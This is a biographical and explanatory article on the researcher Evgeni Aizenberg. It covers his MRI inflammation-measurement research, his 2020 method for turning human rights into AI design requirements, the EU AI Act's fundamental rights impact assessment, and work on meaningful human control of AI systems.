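# Evgeni Aizenberg, researcher on human rights in AI design

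## Education and career, from medical imaging to AI ethics

Evgeni Aizenberg is an engineer and researcher who studies how designers can build respect for human rights into artificial intelligence (AI). Companies and governments use algorithms to inform decisions about hiring, managing employees and policing, and a bad decision can affect a person's dignity, freedom or equal treatment. In *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020), Aizenberg and van den Hoven proposed a way to turn the values behind human rights into concrete requirements for a system. Aizenberg later co-wrote a paper with twelve others on how people can keep meaningful control of AI systems, and then wrote with van den Hoven and the ethicist Matthew Dennis about software that scores job applicants.

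Aizenberg did most of this work as a postdoctoral researcher at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands. Aizenberg previously worked in medical image analysis, developing software to measure disease in scans.

### Boston, Delft and Leiden

Aizenberg received a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from Boston University in 2012, according to the curriculum vitae in Aizenberg's doctoral thesis, *Computer-aided techniques for assessment of MRI-detected inflammation for early identification* (2019). As an undergraduate researcher in the university's Biomedical Optics Lab, Aizenberg wrote a bachelor's thesis on automatically detecting pre-cancer of the colon in endomicroscopy images, which are microscope pictures of tissue inside the living body. The early work also included machine learning itself. The computer science bibliography dblp, under *Evgeni Aizenberg*, lists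 a 2012 conference paper on recognising rotated images with the multi-valued neuron, a type of artificial neuron that computes with complex numbers. A second conference paper, from 2014, gave a least-squares method for training networks of these neurons.

Aizenberg received a master's degree in electrical engineering from TU Delft in 2014. The thesis research, done at the Division of Image Processing (LKEB) of Leiden University Medical Center, was on axial spondyloarthritis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. To follow a patient over time, an expert reader had to find 23 vertebral units in an earlier and a later magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan, line them up by hand and compare the two images side by side. *Computer-Aided Comparative Assessment of Inflammatory Lesions in MRI of the Spine* (Aizenberg, 2014) describes software that locates the vertebrae, aligns the two scans and merges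 them into one image in which colour shows the change. An expert reader's scores using the software agreed strongly with the reference scores for lesions that had fully appeared or fully cleared, presumably the easiest changes to see.

Aizenberg joined LKEB as a doctoral researcher the same year. He worked under the grant for ESMIRA (Early Signs in MRI, Identifying Rheumatoid Arthritis), a project that Berend Stoel led from September 2014 to August 2018. Rheumatoid arthritis is a chronic inflammation that destroys joints, mostly in the hands and feet. According to LKEB's *ESMIRA project*, aggressive early treatment can halt the disease, but doctors have trouble identifying it in time. MRI can detect early inflammation, but scoring the scans by eye is slow and costly and depends on a reader's estimate of volume. The project therefore aimed to automate the measurement and to look for new signs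 of the disease.

Aizenberg received a doctorate from Leiden University on 14 March 2019. Boudewijn Lelieveldt and the rheumatologist Annette van der Helm-van Mil supervised the work, with Stoel as co-supervisor.

### Measuring inflammation in the wrist

One of the four papers in the thesis is about tenosynovitis, inflammation of the lining of a tendon's sheath. Earlier research had found that tenosynovitis on MRI helps predict who will develop rheumatoid arthritis. In the usual scoring method, a trained reader looks at ten tendon regions of the wrist, estimates the thickness of the inflamed tissue in each, and grades it from 0 (normal) to 3 (5 mm or more). *Automatic quantification of tenosynovitis on MRI of the wrist* (Aizenberg, Shamonin and colleagues, 2018) examined whether software could produce a comparable measurement.

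The team studied 563 consecutive patients of Leiden's early arthritis clinic, all with arthritis in at least one joint and symptoms for less than two years. They scanned one wrist of each patient after injecting a contrast agent, which makes inflamed tissue look bright. Two readers without access to the clinical data scored every scan by eye, and the team used the mean of their scores as the reference.

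The software first combined two scans, taken from different directions, into one three-dimensional image. Each scan showed detail of about 0.2 mm within each slice, but the slices were 2 or 3 mm thick, so each scan could supply detail that the other lacked.

Next, the software located the tendons. The researchers had outlined the tendons and bones by hand in the scans of 13 other patients. The software stretched each of these scans to fit the new wrist, then labelled each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) as tendon, bone or neither by majority vote among the 13. After refining the tendon outlines, it marked a 3 mm zone around each tendon, excluding bones and other labelled structures, where inflammation of the sheath should lie.

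What remained was to decide which voxels in the zone were inflamed. A fixed brightness limit would not work, because brightness varies from scan to scan with the contrast agent and the magnetic field. The team used fuzzy clustering instead, a procedure that sorts the voxels of one image into a darker and a brighter group and gives each voxel a probability, p, of belonging to the brighter one. The centre of the brighter group corresponded to healthy lining tissue, so the software discarded every voxel darker than that centre. Among the remaining voxels, p is close to 1 near the centre and falls as a voxel becomes brighter than healthy tissue. A p somewhat below 1 therefore indicated inflammation, and the final measurement was a simple fraction:

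inflammation = (voxels in the zone with 0.82 ≤ p < 0.94) ÷ (all voxels in the zone)

The team chose the two limits and the 3 mm distance using a training set of 60 patients. Patients with little or no inflammation far outnumbered the severe cases, so a plain random sample might have missed the severe ones. Instead, the team drew 20 patients at random from each of three bands of severity. They tried six distances and all combinations of limits in steps of 0.01, and kept the values whose results best matched the readers' scores. They then fixed those values and ran the software on the other 503 patients.

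The correlation between the software's measurements and the readers' scores was 0.90 in these 503 patients, slightly below the 0.93 in the training set. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose together in a perfect straight line, but not that they were equal. Aizenberg and colleagues stated that they had assessed consistency, not absolute agreement. The software clearly tended to measure too high. Patients in whom the readers saw no tenosynovitis still had a median measurement of 0.04, about 14% of the highest value for any patient (0.29). Blood vessels near the tendons were one cause. Another was synovitis, inflammation of the joint lining, which a trained reader can tell apart from tenosynovitis but the software could not.

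The headline figure also covers the whole wrist, and adding up ten regions can hide mistakes in any one of them. In tests on the 13 reference wrists, the tendon-finding step failed outright for the smallest tendon region in three of them. If the software mistook one tendon for another, the total did not change. All the patients came from one clinic and were scanned on one type of scanner, so the result is good evidence that the measurement was feasible there but doesn't show how well it would work elsewhere. An earlier companion study, *Automatic quantification of bone marrow edema on MRI of the wrist* (Aizenberg, Roex and colleagues, 2018), had used much the same steps to measure excess fluid in the bone marrow of 485 patients.

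Dutch doctoral candidates traditionally submit a page of short propositions with the thesis, some about the research and some about science or life in general. None of Aizenberg's eleven propositions is about algorithms that judge people or the ethics of engineering. The closest are two cautions about the use of numbers in medicine. One holds that inflammation on MRI should complement other biological markers, not substitute for them, and the other that quantitative measurements should not be "viewed as a replication" of the standard visual scoring system. Reading these as the start of the later work on hiring would be hindsight, although that work is also about measurement. Inflamed tissue has a volume, and the only difficulty is measuring it well. Years later, Aizenberg took up the question of whether a job applicant's talent for teamwork has a quantity in the same sense.

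### AiTech and the turn to ethics

Aizenberg and van den Hoven posted the first version of their human rights paper on 11 May 2020, less than fourteen months after Aizenberg's doctorate. By then Aizenberg was a postdoctoral researcher at AiTech, TU Delft's multidisciplinary research programme on meaningful human control over autonomous intelligent systems. Humans have meaningful control when an automated system responds to relevant human reasons and its actions can be traced to responsible people. The idea comes from philosophy, and engineers cannot directly turn it into a design. TU Delft presents the programme's joint paper on the subject as an attempt to connect philosophical theory with engineering practice.

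Within AiTech, Aizenberg led a project that was also called Designing for Human Rights in AI. In a staff profile for the programme, Aizenberg described the project's aim as closing socio-technical gaps, those between a technology and the people and organisations around it. It sought to do this through a design process founded on human rights values, field studies of the setting in which a system will operate, and the direct involvement of people who use the system or are affected by it. Aizenberg argued that hard problems of this kind require work across technical and social disciplines, in research, in daily practice and in the education of future AI professionals. The profile also lists Data Crow Watch, a blog in which Aizenberg wrote about these subjects for the general public.

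TU Delft, in *AiTech paper "Designing for Human Rights in AI" published in Big Data & Society*, described two sides of the problem. Engineers often develop technical solutions without studying the social setting or hearing from the people the technology affects. Those who call for more ethical AI often stress transparency, explainability and fairness but give developers little idea of how to proceed. Someone with Aizenberg's training could speak to the first group, while van den Hoven, a philosopher of technology ethics in TU Delft's Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management, supplied much of the second group's expertise. Aizenberg's post was in the Faculty of Electrical Engineering, Mathematics and Computer Science, according to the university's record of Aizenberg, Dennis and van den Hoven (2023), *Examining the assumptions of AI hiring assessments and their impact*.

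Some databases wrongly place Aizenberg at Eindhoven University of Technology in 2022. Dennis and Aizenberg edited a collection of articles on AI in human resources that year, and the publisher printed Dennis's Eindhoven address for both of them on their introduction, *The Ethics of AI in Human Resources* (2022). Dennis and Aizenberg's *Correction to the Ethics of AI in Human Resources* (2023) lists only Dennis at Eindhoven and gives Aizenberg two Delft affiliations, the Department of Intelligent Systems and AiTech.

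### Present position

Aizenberg's latest publication, the hiring paper from October 2023, gives a Delft affiliation. The AiTech profile lists Aizenberg as a postdoctoral researcher, but it is undated and doesn't show whether Aizenberg still holds that position.

The evidence for Aizenberg's later posts is weak and partly contradictory. The main source is the entry *Evgeni Aizenberg* in The Org, a commercial directory of company staff. As of February 2026, the entry gave the job title "Technoloog algoritmes en AI toezicht" (technologist for the supervision of algorithms and AI) and the location The Hague. But the text below the title described Aizenberg as currently an assistant professor at the University of Twente, in the eastern Netherlands.

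The entry gives a Dutch job title but no employer. The employer may be the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch Data Protection Authority, but the directory offers little evidence for this. A similar entry for the authority's chief information security officer, The Org's *Wouter-Jan van der Woude*, also lists The Hague as the location, but many other public bodies have offices there. The title would suit the authority, which has coordinated the supervision of algorithms and AI since January 2023 in cases where other Dutch regulators are also involved, according to its *Democratische beheersing van algoritmes en AI* (2025). It maps the overall risks of such systems and tries to improve cooperation among the regulators, with particular attention to non-discrimination, arbitrariness and transparency. These concerns are close to those of Aizenberg's research, so the job is plausible but unconfirmed.

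Indirect evidence suggests that Aizenberg held a post at the University of Twente at some point after Delft. The university's research portal lists both the hiring paper and the wrist study by Aizenberg and colleagues, and marks the wrist study as "externally published". The wrist study is the stronger evidence because its authors all worked in Leiden or Rotterdam at the time, and universities commonly add a new employee's older publications to their portals. The portal entries give neither a title nor dates for the post.

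Aizenberg may have moved from Delft to Twente and then to a job in AI supervision, with The Org updating the job title in its directory entry but keeping the older text. This is a guess, and the supervisory job could instead have come before Twente if the title is the older part. The evidence for both the assistant professorship and the supervisory job comes from The Org, and it is too weak to state either as Aizenberg's present position.

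## Turning human rights into design requirements, 2020

Aizenberg and van den Hoven published *Designing for Human Rights in AI* in the journal *Big Data & Society* in the second half of 2020. It started from the gap between engineers who overlook the social setting and ethicists who call for transparency without practical guidance. Engineers who want a fair algorithm tend to choose a mathematical definition of fairness and look only at the model, its inputs and its outputs. In 2019, the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and colleagues had called this the formalism trap, arguing that no formula captures all of fairness because it depends on context and procedure and people can dispute it. A benefits office could equalise its software's error rates between men and women and publish a description of the model, as the engineers and ethicists advise, without learning what a wrong decision does to a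 claimant.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven proposed a design process instead of a technical fix. It belongs to Design for Values, an approach that explicitly translates moral and social values into design requirements for a particular context. Van den Hoven had co-edited a handbook on the approach in 2015. The process draws on two older methods. Value Sensitive Design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed, combines conceptual, empirical and technical study of the values a technology affects. In Participatory Design, the people affected by a technology help to design it. The new part was to put human rights at the top of the structure and work out what they imply for AI.

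### From a value to a requirement

The main tool is the values hierarchy, a diagram that the philosopher Ibo van de Poel described in 2013. Values such as privacy are at the top. The next level contains norms, which are properties or capabilities that a technology should have to support the value. The bottom level contains requirements concrete enough to build. These can be technical, or they can concern how an organisation works or how its staff deal with people.

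Aizenberg and van den Hoven used privacy as their example. In a particular setting, the stakeholders (anyone who uses a system or is affected by it) might decide that privacy means that people give informed consent to the processing of their data, that the data stay confidential, and that people can have their data erased. Designers then turn each norm into a requirement, which they can break down further. For informed consent, the requirement is a positive opt-in, so the system processes none of a person's data until that person explicitly gives permission. For confidentiality, it is homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data while they remain encrypted, so whoever runs the computation never sees them.

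The upper levels of the diagram don't determine the lower ones. For example, consent means little to an employee who would lose the job by refusing, so in a workplace the same value might require a ban on collecting the data at all. The diagram helps people debate these choices because a critic can object to a particular link and propose another.

Stakeholders must also give a reason for each link. Van de Poel described the connection from a lower element to a higher one as "for the sake of". For example, designers require an opt-in for the sake of consent, and consent for the sake of privacy. The lower element can be a means to the higher one, a goal that contributes to it, a condition that enables it without contributing directly, or the removal of an obstacle, and stakeholders have to state which of these they mean. Someone who wants a right to erasure, for instance, must explain why erasing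 data serves privacy in this setting. If the explanation fails, the requirement is not justified.

### Working with stakeholders

Designers fill in the diagram through three kinds of investigation, which come from Value Sensitive Design. In conceptual investigations, they identify the people and values at stake and propose what the values mean in the setting. In empirical investigations, they find out what those people need, think and experience. In technical investigations, they build and evaluate solutions. The three can overlap or happen in any order, and designers go through them several times. For example, if a study of a first prototype reveals a new conflict between values, the designers return to conceptual work. Programmers who use Agile methods already build and revise in short cycles, and Aizenberg and van den Hoven thought this similarity could help connect the approach to engineering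 practice.

The empirical work can use surveys, interviews, observation, cards that prompt discussion, and prototypes that stakeholders help make. Designers can also write value scenarios, imagined stories about the technology in use that help reveal possible misuse and long-term effects. In Participatory Design, designers put off the obvious technical solution so that people who would otherwise be overlooked can suggest alternatives. If a participant stops contributing, the designers step back and check whether the process still has room for that person.

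Studying the setting should also show which tasks to leave to people. For this, the paper uses the "Nature-of-Activities" approach of the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio and colleagues, which separates the goal of an activity from the value of the practice itself. For example, a university might want an algorithm to draw up students' study plans, which an academic counsellor normally does in a one-to-one meeting. The goal is a set of courses that fits the student's specialisation, past courses and grades, and software could plausibly achieve that. But the counsellor also gets to know the student, encourages interests outside the student's comfort zone and offers support when the student is anxious. A university is a community of learning that depends on trust and open communication, so ending the meetings would take away something that a better study plan could not replace. One sensible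 result would be to let software check the course requirements and leave the conversation to the counsellor. This example is hypothetical, and the method would require asking students whether they value the meetings that much.

### Dignity and the values below it

A values hierarchy can start from any values, so designers have to choose which values go at the top. Aizenberg and van den Hoven took their top-level values from the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union. They put human dignity first because the Charter's official explanations call it "the real basis of fundamental rights".

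Dignity is hard to define, so the paper approaches it through its violations, using three categories from a 2015 lecture by the philosopher Moshe Halbertal. Humiliation means making people helpless or insignificant, or taking away their control over how they are represented. An opaque and biased decision by an algorithm can do this. Instrumentalisation means treating someone as exchangeable and merely as a means, as when companies collect data on millions of people only to sell advertising. The third category, rejection of one's gift, means making a person superfluous and refusing to acknowledge what they contribute or could become. Automation may do this to whole communities of workers. The categories make dignity much easier to use in design, because an engineer can hardly test software for dignity itself but can check whether a rejected applicant has any way to contest the decision.

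Freedom, equality, solidarity and the right to life form the second level, and each serves dignity. The Charter places the right to life in its chapter on dignity, but the paper lists it with the other three because it bears directly on safety. Privacy, transparency, non-discrimination and safety, the terms most familiar from AI ethics, form the third level. Privacy serves both freedom and equality, and transparency serves both freedom and solidarity. The list is open to additions, and everything below this level depends on context. Van den Hoven kept this view in later work. Buijsman, Klenk and van den Hoven wrote in *Ethics of AI* (2025) that overviews of values are a good starting point but frequently fall short, because ethical problems vary with context.

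Much of the argument depends on the links between levels. For example, an employee who cannot contest an algorithm's score of their performance can do well only by behaving as the algorithm rewards, which is a loss of freedom. Freedom therefore requires transparency, meaning a justification that the employee can understand and a real chance to challenge it, with the burden of proof on whoever runs the system. What counts as understandable depends on who is challenging the score, so designers have to work it out with those people. Two ideas from this analysis became central to the later work on hiring. Autonomy over self-representation is a person's ability to present themselves and negotiate how others see them. Data determinism is the practice of judging people by data-based predictions about them.

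The main warning about equality is that deleting sex or ethnic origin from the data does not prevent discrimination. Solidarity has less familiar consequences. An algorithm that relies on statistical correlations compares a person with the population in its training data, so it can fail to account for what losing a job or raising a child alone means for that person. Solidarity can also affect how quickly jobs are automated. A bus company might profit from replacing its drivers with self-driving vehicles at once, but replacing them gradually would give them time to retrain. The resulting non-technical requirement would be a schedule and a training programme.

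Sometimes no available design meets the requirements, which can prompt engineers to invent a better one. If they can't, Aizenberg and van den Hoven concluded, responsible design means recognising that AI would be harmful in that setting and rejecting it. Stakeholders can use the hierarchy to trace an unmet requirement up to the norm, the value and finally the right that would suffer. The paper compares such a refusal to the certification of cars, aircraft and bridges. But certification works because somebody has the power to withhold it, and the method alone gives nobody that power, so a company could pay for the whole process, be advised not to build the product, and build it anyway.

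### Who decides, and by which values

Aizenberg and van den Hoven listed several unsettled questions: who chooses the stakeholders and how, how anyone can tell whether the stakeholders agree, who decides that the investigations have gone through enough rounds, and whether an outside body should certify the process. Their partial answer was that whoever introduces an AI system, public or private, has the main responsibility for designing it with human rights in mind, and that the state and democratic institutions should oversee the process, check it and rule on disputes that stakeholders cannot resolve. For the rest, they looked to experience, first from case studies and later from sector-specific design protocols and certification.

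This leaves the choice of stakeholders largely to the organisation that wants the system, which has an interest in choosing agreeable ones. *Research summary* (Thompson, 2020), written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, recommends involving as broad a population as possible, but that doesn't help a designer with room for twenty people. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) similarly criticises Value Sensitive Design in general for leaving the designer to decide whose perspectives take priority. It proposes putting marginalised people's perspectives first, drawing on critical race theory, a body of thought about how institutions sustain racial inequality. This gives designers a rule for setting priorities, but they would first have to accept the theory.

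*Project HERMES*, a project on recommender systems at the Slovak institute KInIT, used a more modest rule. The organisers sorted stakeholders into four categories and gave priority in their workshops to groups that were highly affected but often underrepresented. Participants then ranked values from a list of 31, which gave a top ten for each group. All the groups shared some priorities but differed strikingly on others, and business participants stressed organisational goals. The project used a simplified version of van de Poel's hierarchy, and it shows why disagreement is a serious problem for the method, since a hierarchy can display a disagreement clearly without giving anyone a reason to change their position.

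Putting dignity at the top does not settle such conflicts either. Freedom and equality both serve dignity, so people who want to protect free speech online and people who want to restrict hate speech can both appeal to dignity. The paper identifies this conflict and calls for careful discussion in context. It leaves unresolved disputes to the state but gives no standard for deciding them.

There is also an older objection to asking stakeholders about values at all. As *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) recounts, the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued that Value Sensitive Design cannot separate "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes and whims". Manders-Huits, Jacobs and Huldtgren wanted designers to combine the method with an explicit ethical framework. Aizenberg and van den Hoven do this only for their top-level values, which come from the Charter, so a company's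 wish for higher sales cannot become one of them. At the lower levels, stakeholders decide what a value means in their setting, and they may settle for a weak version of privacy because it is convenient. Having to give reasons for each link offers some protection, but only if someone is willing to challenge bad reasons.

The 2020 paper uses the EU Charter because the authors saw it as the most widely shared and institutionalised set of values among the member states. They thought an analysis based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights would have had to be more abstract to avoid imposing one region's outlook on the others. They acknowledged that their choice built a bias into the work, and offered the process as an example that other regions could adapt. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) instead treats human rights doctrine as a baseline, recognised across cultures,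 on which people can build for specific contexts. In practice the two positions are close, since both leave the details to be settled locally. The regional choice is a bigger problem for a system that one company sells in many countries, and the 2020 paper offers little guidance on such systems.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven treated rights as moral values and not as law, reasoning that stakeholders might then arrive at requirements that go beyond what the law currently demands. This is an advantage when technology changes faster than legislation. The drawback is that case law no longer settles what a right covers or how to weigh it against others, and stakeholders cannot ask a court to enforce a requirement that has no basis in law.

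Critics doubt even the legal version. Su (2022) reviewed complaints that human rights law is ineffective in AI governance, cannot bring about structural change and can be co-opted, and concluded that it has a role but that expectations should be tempered. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, cites the legal scholar Martti Koskenniemi, who saw advantages in keeping human rights experts outside routine administration as watchdogs and critics. Neither work is about the 2020 paper, but co-optation is a plausible danger for its approach too, since the company that organises the consultation could later present it as proof of good conduct.

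### Human rights impact assessment and the AI Act

Aizenberg and van den Hoven drew part of their answer on responsibility from the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), which hold that companies should avoid contributing to human rights harms and address those that occur. One way to do so is a human rights impact assessment, in which an organisation studies how its activities may affect people's rights and consults those people. Aizenberg and van den Hoven noted that this overlaps heavily with their own process, but that an assessment mainly identifies negative effects ("what not"), while Design for Values also turns people's positive needs into design choices ("what yes"). They therefore recommended using the assessment to identify concerns and the hierarchy to convert them into requirements.

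The EU has since written a form of impact assessment into law. Article 27 of its AI Act, which the European Commission publishes on its AI Act Service Desk (*Article 27*), concerns systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of the field in which people use them, with an exception for critical infrastructure. Public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use such a system. So must organisations that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment has six parts:

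- the process in which the organisation will use the system
- the period and frequency of use
- the categories of people and groups that the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- the measures to take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints

The organisation must report the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when circumstances change. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the system's provider. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also lets it refer to or copy from any data protection assessment it has already done. The same law postponed the rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the October 2026 update of European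 Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, the third of which contains Article 27.

Article 27 is enforceable but narrow compared with the 2020 proposal. None of the six parts requires an organisation to consult the people concerned, state which values the system should support or consider doing without AI. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, often after a supplier has made the main design decisions. Most private employers that buy software to score job applicants won't have to carry out the assessment, although the Act counts such software as high-risk. In *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) examined whether the model is adequate and argued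 that AI's potential effects go beyond the 23 rights the Act identifies.

### Applications since 2020

The case studies the paper called for have been slow to appear. TU Delft's project page lists one practical application, about job seekers' self-representation. No published study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have taken an AI system from the Charter's values to a finished design. *REConnect* (2025), *Co-Producing AI* (2025) and *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), all about involving people in the design of technology, cite the paper, but this is not evidence that its method works.

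Projects that used similar steps, whether or not they took them from this paper, provide better evidence. In *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues (2025) describe their work on a healthcare application that detects and helps prevent flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease. They identified values such as autonomy, worked out what these meant in that setting, and translated them into design implications for the system's behavior. This supports the claim that the translation is possible for a real product.

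*From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (2026) concerns a proposed tool for assessing wildfire risk in Los Angeles County. The research team grouped what participants told them into nine "value dimensions", which include practical constraints as well as values, and derived one or more design requirements from each finding. They also recorded what might happen if designers ignored each dimension. The researchers wrote the requirements themselves and call them provisional until residents have taken part in co-design and the team has evaluated a prototype. It is therefore too early to know whether a tool built this way would serve residents better than one designed without them.

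## Keeping AI systems under meaningful human control, 2021 to 2023

A values hierarchy helps designers decide what a system should do, but it doesn't settle who is responsible if the system harms someone. Responsibility is usually easy to assign with a simple tool. A person who attacks somebody with a hammer is responsible for the injury, and the manufacturer is responsible if the head flies off during normal use. It is harder to assign with software that learns from data, because its programmers may be unable to predict or explain a particular decision and its users may have had no chance to prevent it. If blaming either would be unfair, there may be nobody to hold responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem as a responsibility gap in 2004.

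The problem became prominent in the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many scholars and policymakers agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but had no detailed theory of what this meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They also described how, even when everyone involved means well, there can be nobody who both understands a weapon and feels responsible for what it does. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that commanders will decide when to use it. The commanders accept that duty but overestimate the weapon because of poor training.

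### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of responsibility for ordinary human actions. According to this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia can stop someone from acting on reasons they accept, and brainwashing can produce decisions that aren't really theirs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated an automated system as part of the process through which people act, and turned the two requirements into conditions for the system.

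The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The test, from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is what the system would do if things were different. For example, an image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies and gave good results, but most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, so it was tracking the snow. To pass the test, a weapon must both detect whether there are children at the target and change its behavior when the commander's reasons for attacking change.

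The relevant reasons can belong to people other than the system's operator. A self-driving car should follow traffic law, which expresses the reasons of legislators, even if the driver interprets it differently. Designers can also improve tracking by changing the system's surroundings. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control in a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

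The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving, where the driver may be incapable of responsible action at the moment of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink. The same person must have both kinds of understanding, so the programmers and commanders in the weapon example don't meet the condition, because each group has only one.

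Neither condition requires a person to approve every action or to be nearby. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in the process but doesn't have meaningful control of it. Meaningful control doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions and is clearly to blame.

### Four properties for designers

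These conditions still leave engineers to work out whose reasons count and how a machine could respond to them. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) tried to make the conditions usable by deriving four properties that a system should have. Aizenberg is listed third of the paper's thirteen authors, all from AiTech, and is one of five joint first authors. The paper does not list individual contributions, so its argument is attributed here to the whole group. They first posted it in December 2021 as *Meaningful human control over AI systems: beyond talking the talk*, and it appeared in the 2023 volume of the journal *AI and Ethics*.

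The authors came from engineering, computer science, philosophy, ethnography and design. They brainstormed solutions that might connect the goal of meaningful human control with the principles of tracking and tracing, then grouped the ideas into themes. To illustrate the results, they imagined a car that can usually complete a whole trip by itself, an ability its manufacturer advertises. The driver may let go of the wheel but must supervise the car constantly and take over on request. The car asks for help with a visual message and a loud sound, but it does not check whether the driver is paying attention.

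The first property is a moral operational design domain. Carmakers already specify an operational design domain, the roads, weather and traffic in which they intend the automation to work. The moral version also covers what the system ought and ought not to do. For a car, it might include avoiding accidents, shortening journeys and giving older people more independence, and these aims can conflict. Designers must define the domain explicitly, for example through case reviews, interviews and workshops, and then build in constraints that keep the system inside it. Physical limits are easier to enforce, since software can already confine a drone to a permitted area. Moral limits are blurred because people disagree about them and cannot quantify them, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues wanted people, not software, to decide when to depart from them. The property supports tracking by confining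 the system to behavior that people consider acceptable, and it supports tracing by making the moral stakes clear to those in charge.

People and software also need compatible representations of the task, of each other's abilities and of the reasons in the moral domain. A dangerous mismatch occurs if the driver assumes the car is in control while its software has assigned control to the driver. The imaginary manufacturer makes this more likely by advertising autonomy while requiring constant supervision. Designers have to decide what information the driver and the software need, such as whether the software needs only a pedestrian's position and path or also an estimate of their age and intentions. They also have to decide how to keep that information up to date through training, displays or the car's movements. Compatible representations mainly serve tracking, because a car cannot respond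 to a reason its software doesn't represent in any form.

The next property concerns the balance between what people answer for and what they can do. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopted a rule from earlier work by Frank Flemisch and colleagues on shared control:

responsibility ≤ authority to control ≤ ability to control

The driver has the authority to steer or brake at any time. But after an hour of watching, the driver may no longer know what is happening on the road, and after years of watching may have lost some driving skill. A last-second warning leaves no time to act. The driver's responsibility then exceeds their ability, and the driver becomes a scapegoat. Designers therefore need realistic evidence of what people can do in that position. They can respond with training, a safe fallback state, or shared control, in which the person and the automation steer together. The property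 supports tracking because a capable driver can bring the car back into its moral domain, and tracing because it is then fair to hold the driver responsible.

Finally, the system's actions should be explicitly linked to the decisions of people who know that they are responsible. A forward link means that whoever makes a morally significant decision knows at the time that they are responsible for it. If the car pulls over after recognising an accident, for example, it should remind the driver of the duty to help the victims. A backward link means that people can readily find the human decisions behind any outcome. If the car injured someone, investigators should be able to identify who approved the timing of the warnings and why. Designers must log such decisions, and the group recommended using the values hierarchy to record the reasons for them. This property serves tracing. The group acknowledged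 that it may be more demanding than the 2018 condition, but thought this necessary so that others can inspect the links. Such records are hard to keep complete when many people and devices contribute to one outcome.

### Control of hiring software

The group's other example is software that scores recorded video interviews. It links applicants' facial expressions, words and tone of voice to traits such as creativity, using interviews and performance reviews of current employees. The employer sets a pass mark. Applicants never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer receives an explanation.

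The moral domain of such a system would have to include the employer's wish to reduce discrimination and the applicants' autonomy over self-representation. Employers, applicants and the software would need to use compatible definitions of competence, which is difficult because what counts as teamwork or creativity depends on the job and is open to dispute. Applicants would need feedback to represent themselves, and managers would need to take a real part in the assessment. The links would require explanations connecting what an applicant did in the interview to what competence means in that job.

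A hypothetical case in Kozlovski (2025), *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, shows why final authority is not enough. Herbert, a personnel executive, rejects an applicant on the recommendation of accredited software whose reasoning he cannot see. The software is biased against Black women, but he has no reason to suspect this. Although Herbert made the decision, he cannot give the real reason for it, so he cannot properly answer for the discrimination.

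### Measuring control

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues described each property as a matter of degree and did not say how much of it is enough. One could object that nobody can then check whether a system has the properties. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tried to measure aspects of three of them in a driving simulator at Delft. They left out the moral domain, which was the same in all the automated trials. Three of the study's eight authors also worked on the AiTech paper.

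The team asked 24 drivers to overtake slower traffic on a two-lane road. The car kept a constant speed of 50 km/h and partly steered itself. In each of eight automated trials, it headed towards a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a collision. In four of these trials, the driver and the automation turned the wheel together and could sense each other's force. In the other four, the driver took over completely by applying force to the wheel, and the automation resumed after the driver eased off. After each trial, the drivers rated statements on a scale of 1 to 10, including that they had enough control, that the car understood their intentions and that they felt responsible.

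The team had predicted 15 links between these ratings and the drivers' behavior, and the data confirmed one. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. This rating measured only the driver's feeling, because the automation followed a pre-recorded path and had no model of the driver.

Slower reactions to the failure also went with a stronger feeling of control, a statistically significant result in the opposite direction to the prediction. George and colleagues suggested that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may feel like more control. Complacency doesn't fit the comparison between the two types of steering, because drivers reacted faster and also tended to report more control when they steered together with the automation. Drivers felt responsible under both types of steering, and the team thought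 that telling them about their responsibility beforehand had been enough to produce this feeling. A person can therefore have the awareness that a forward link requires without having the ability that should go with it.

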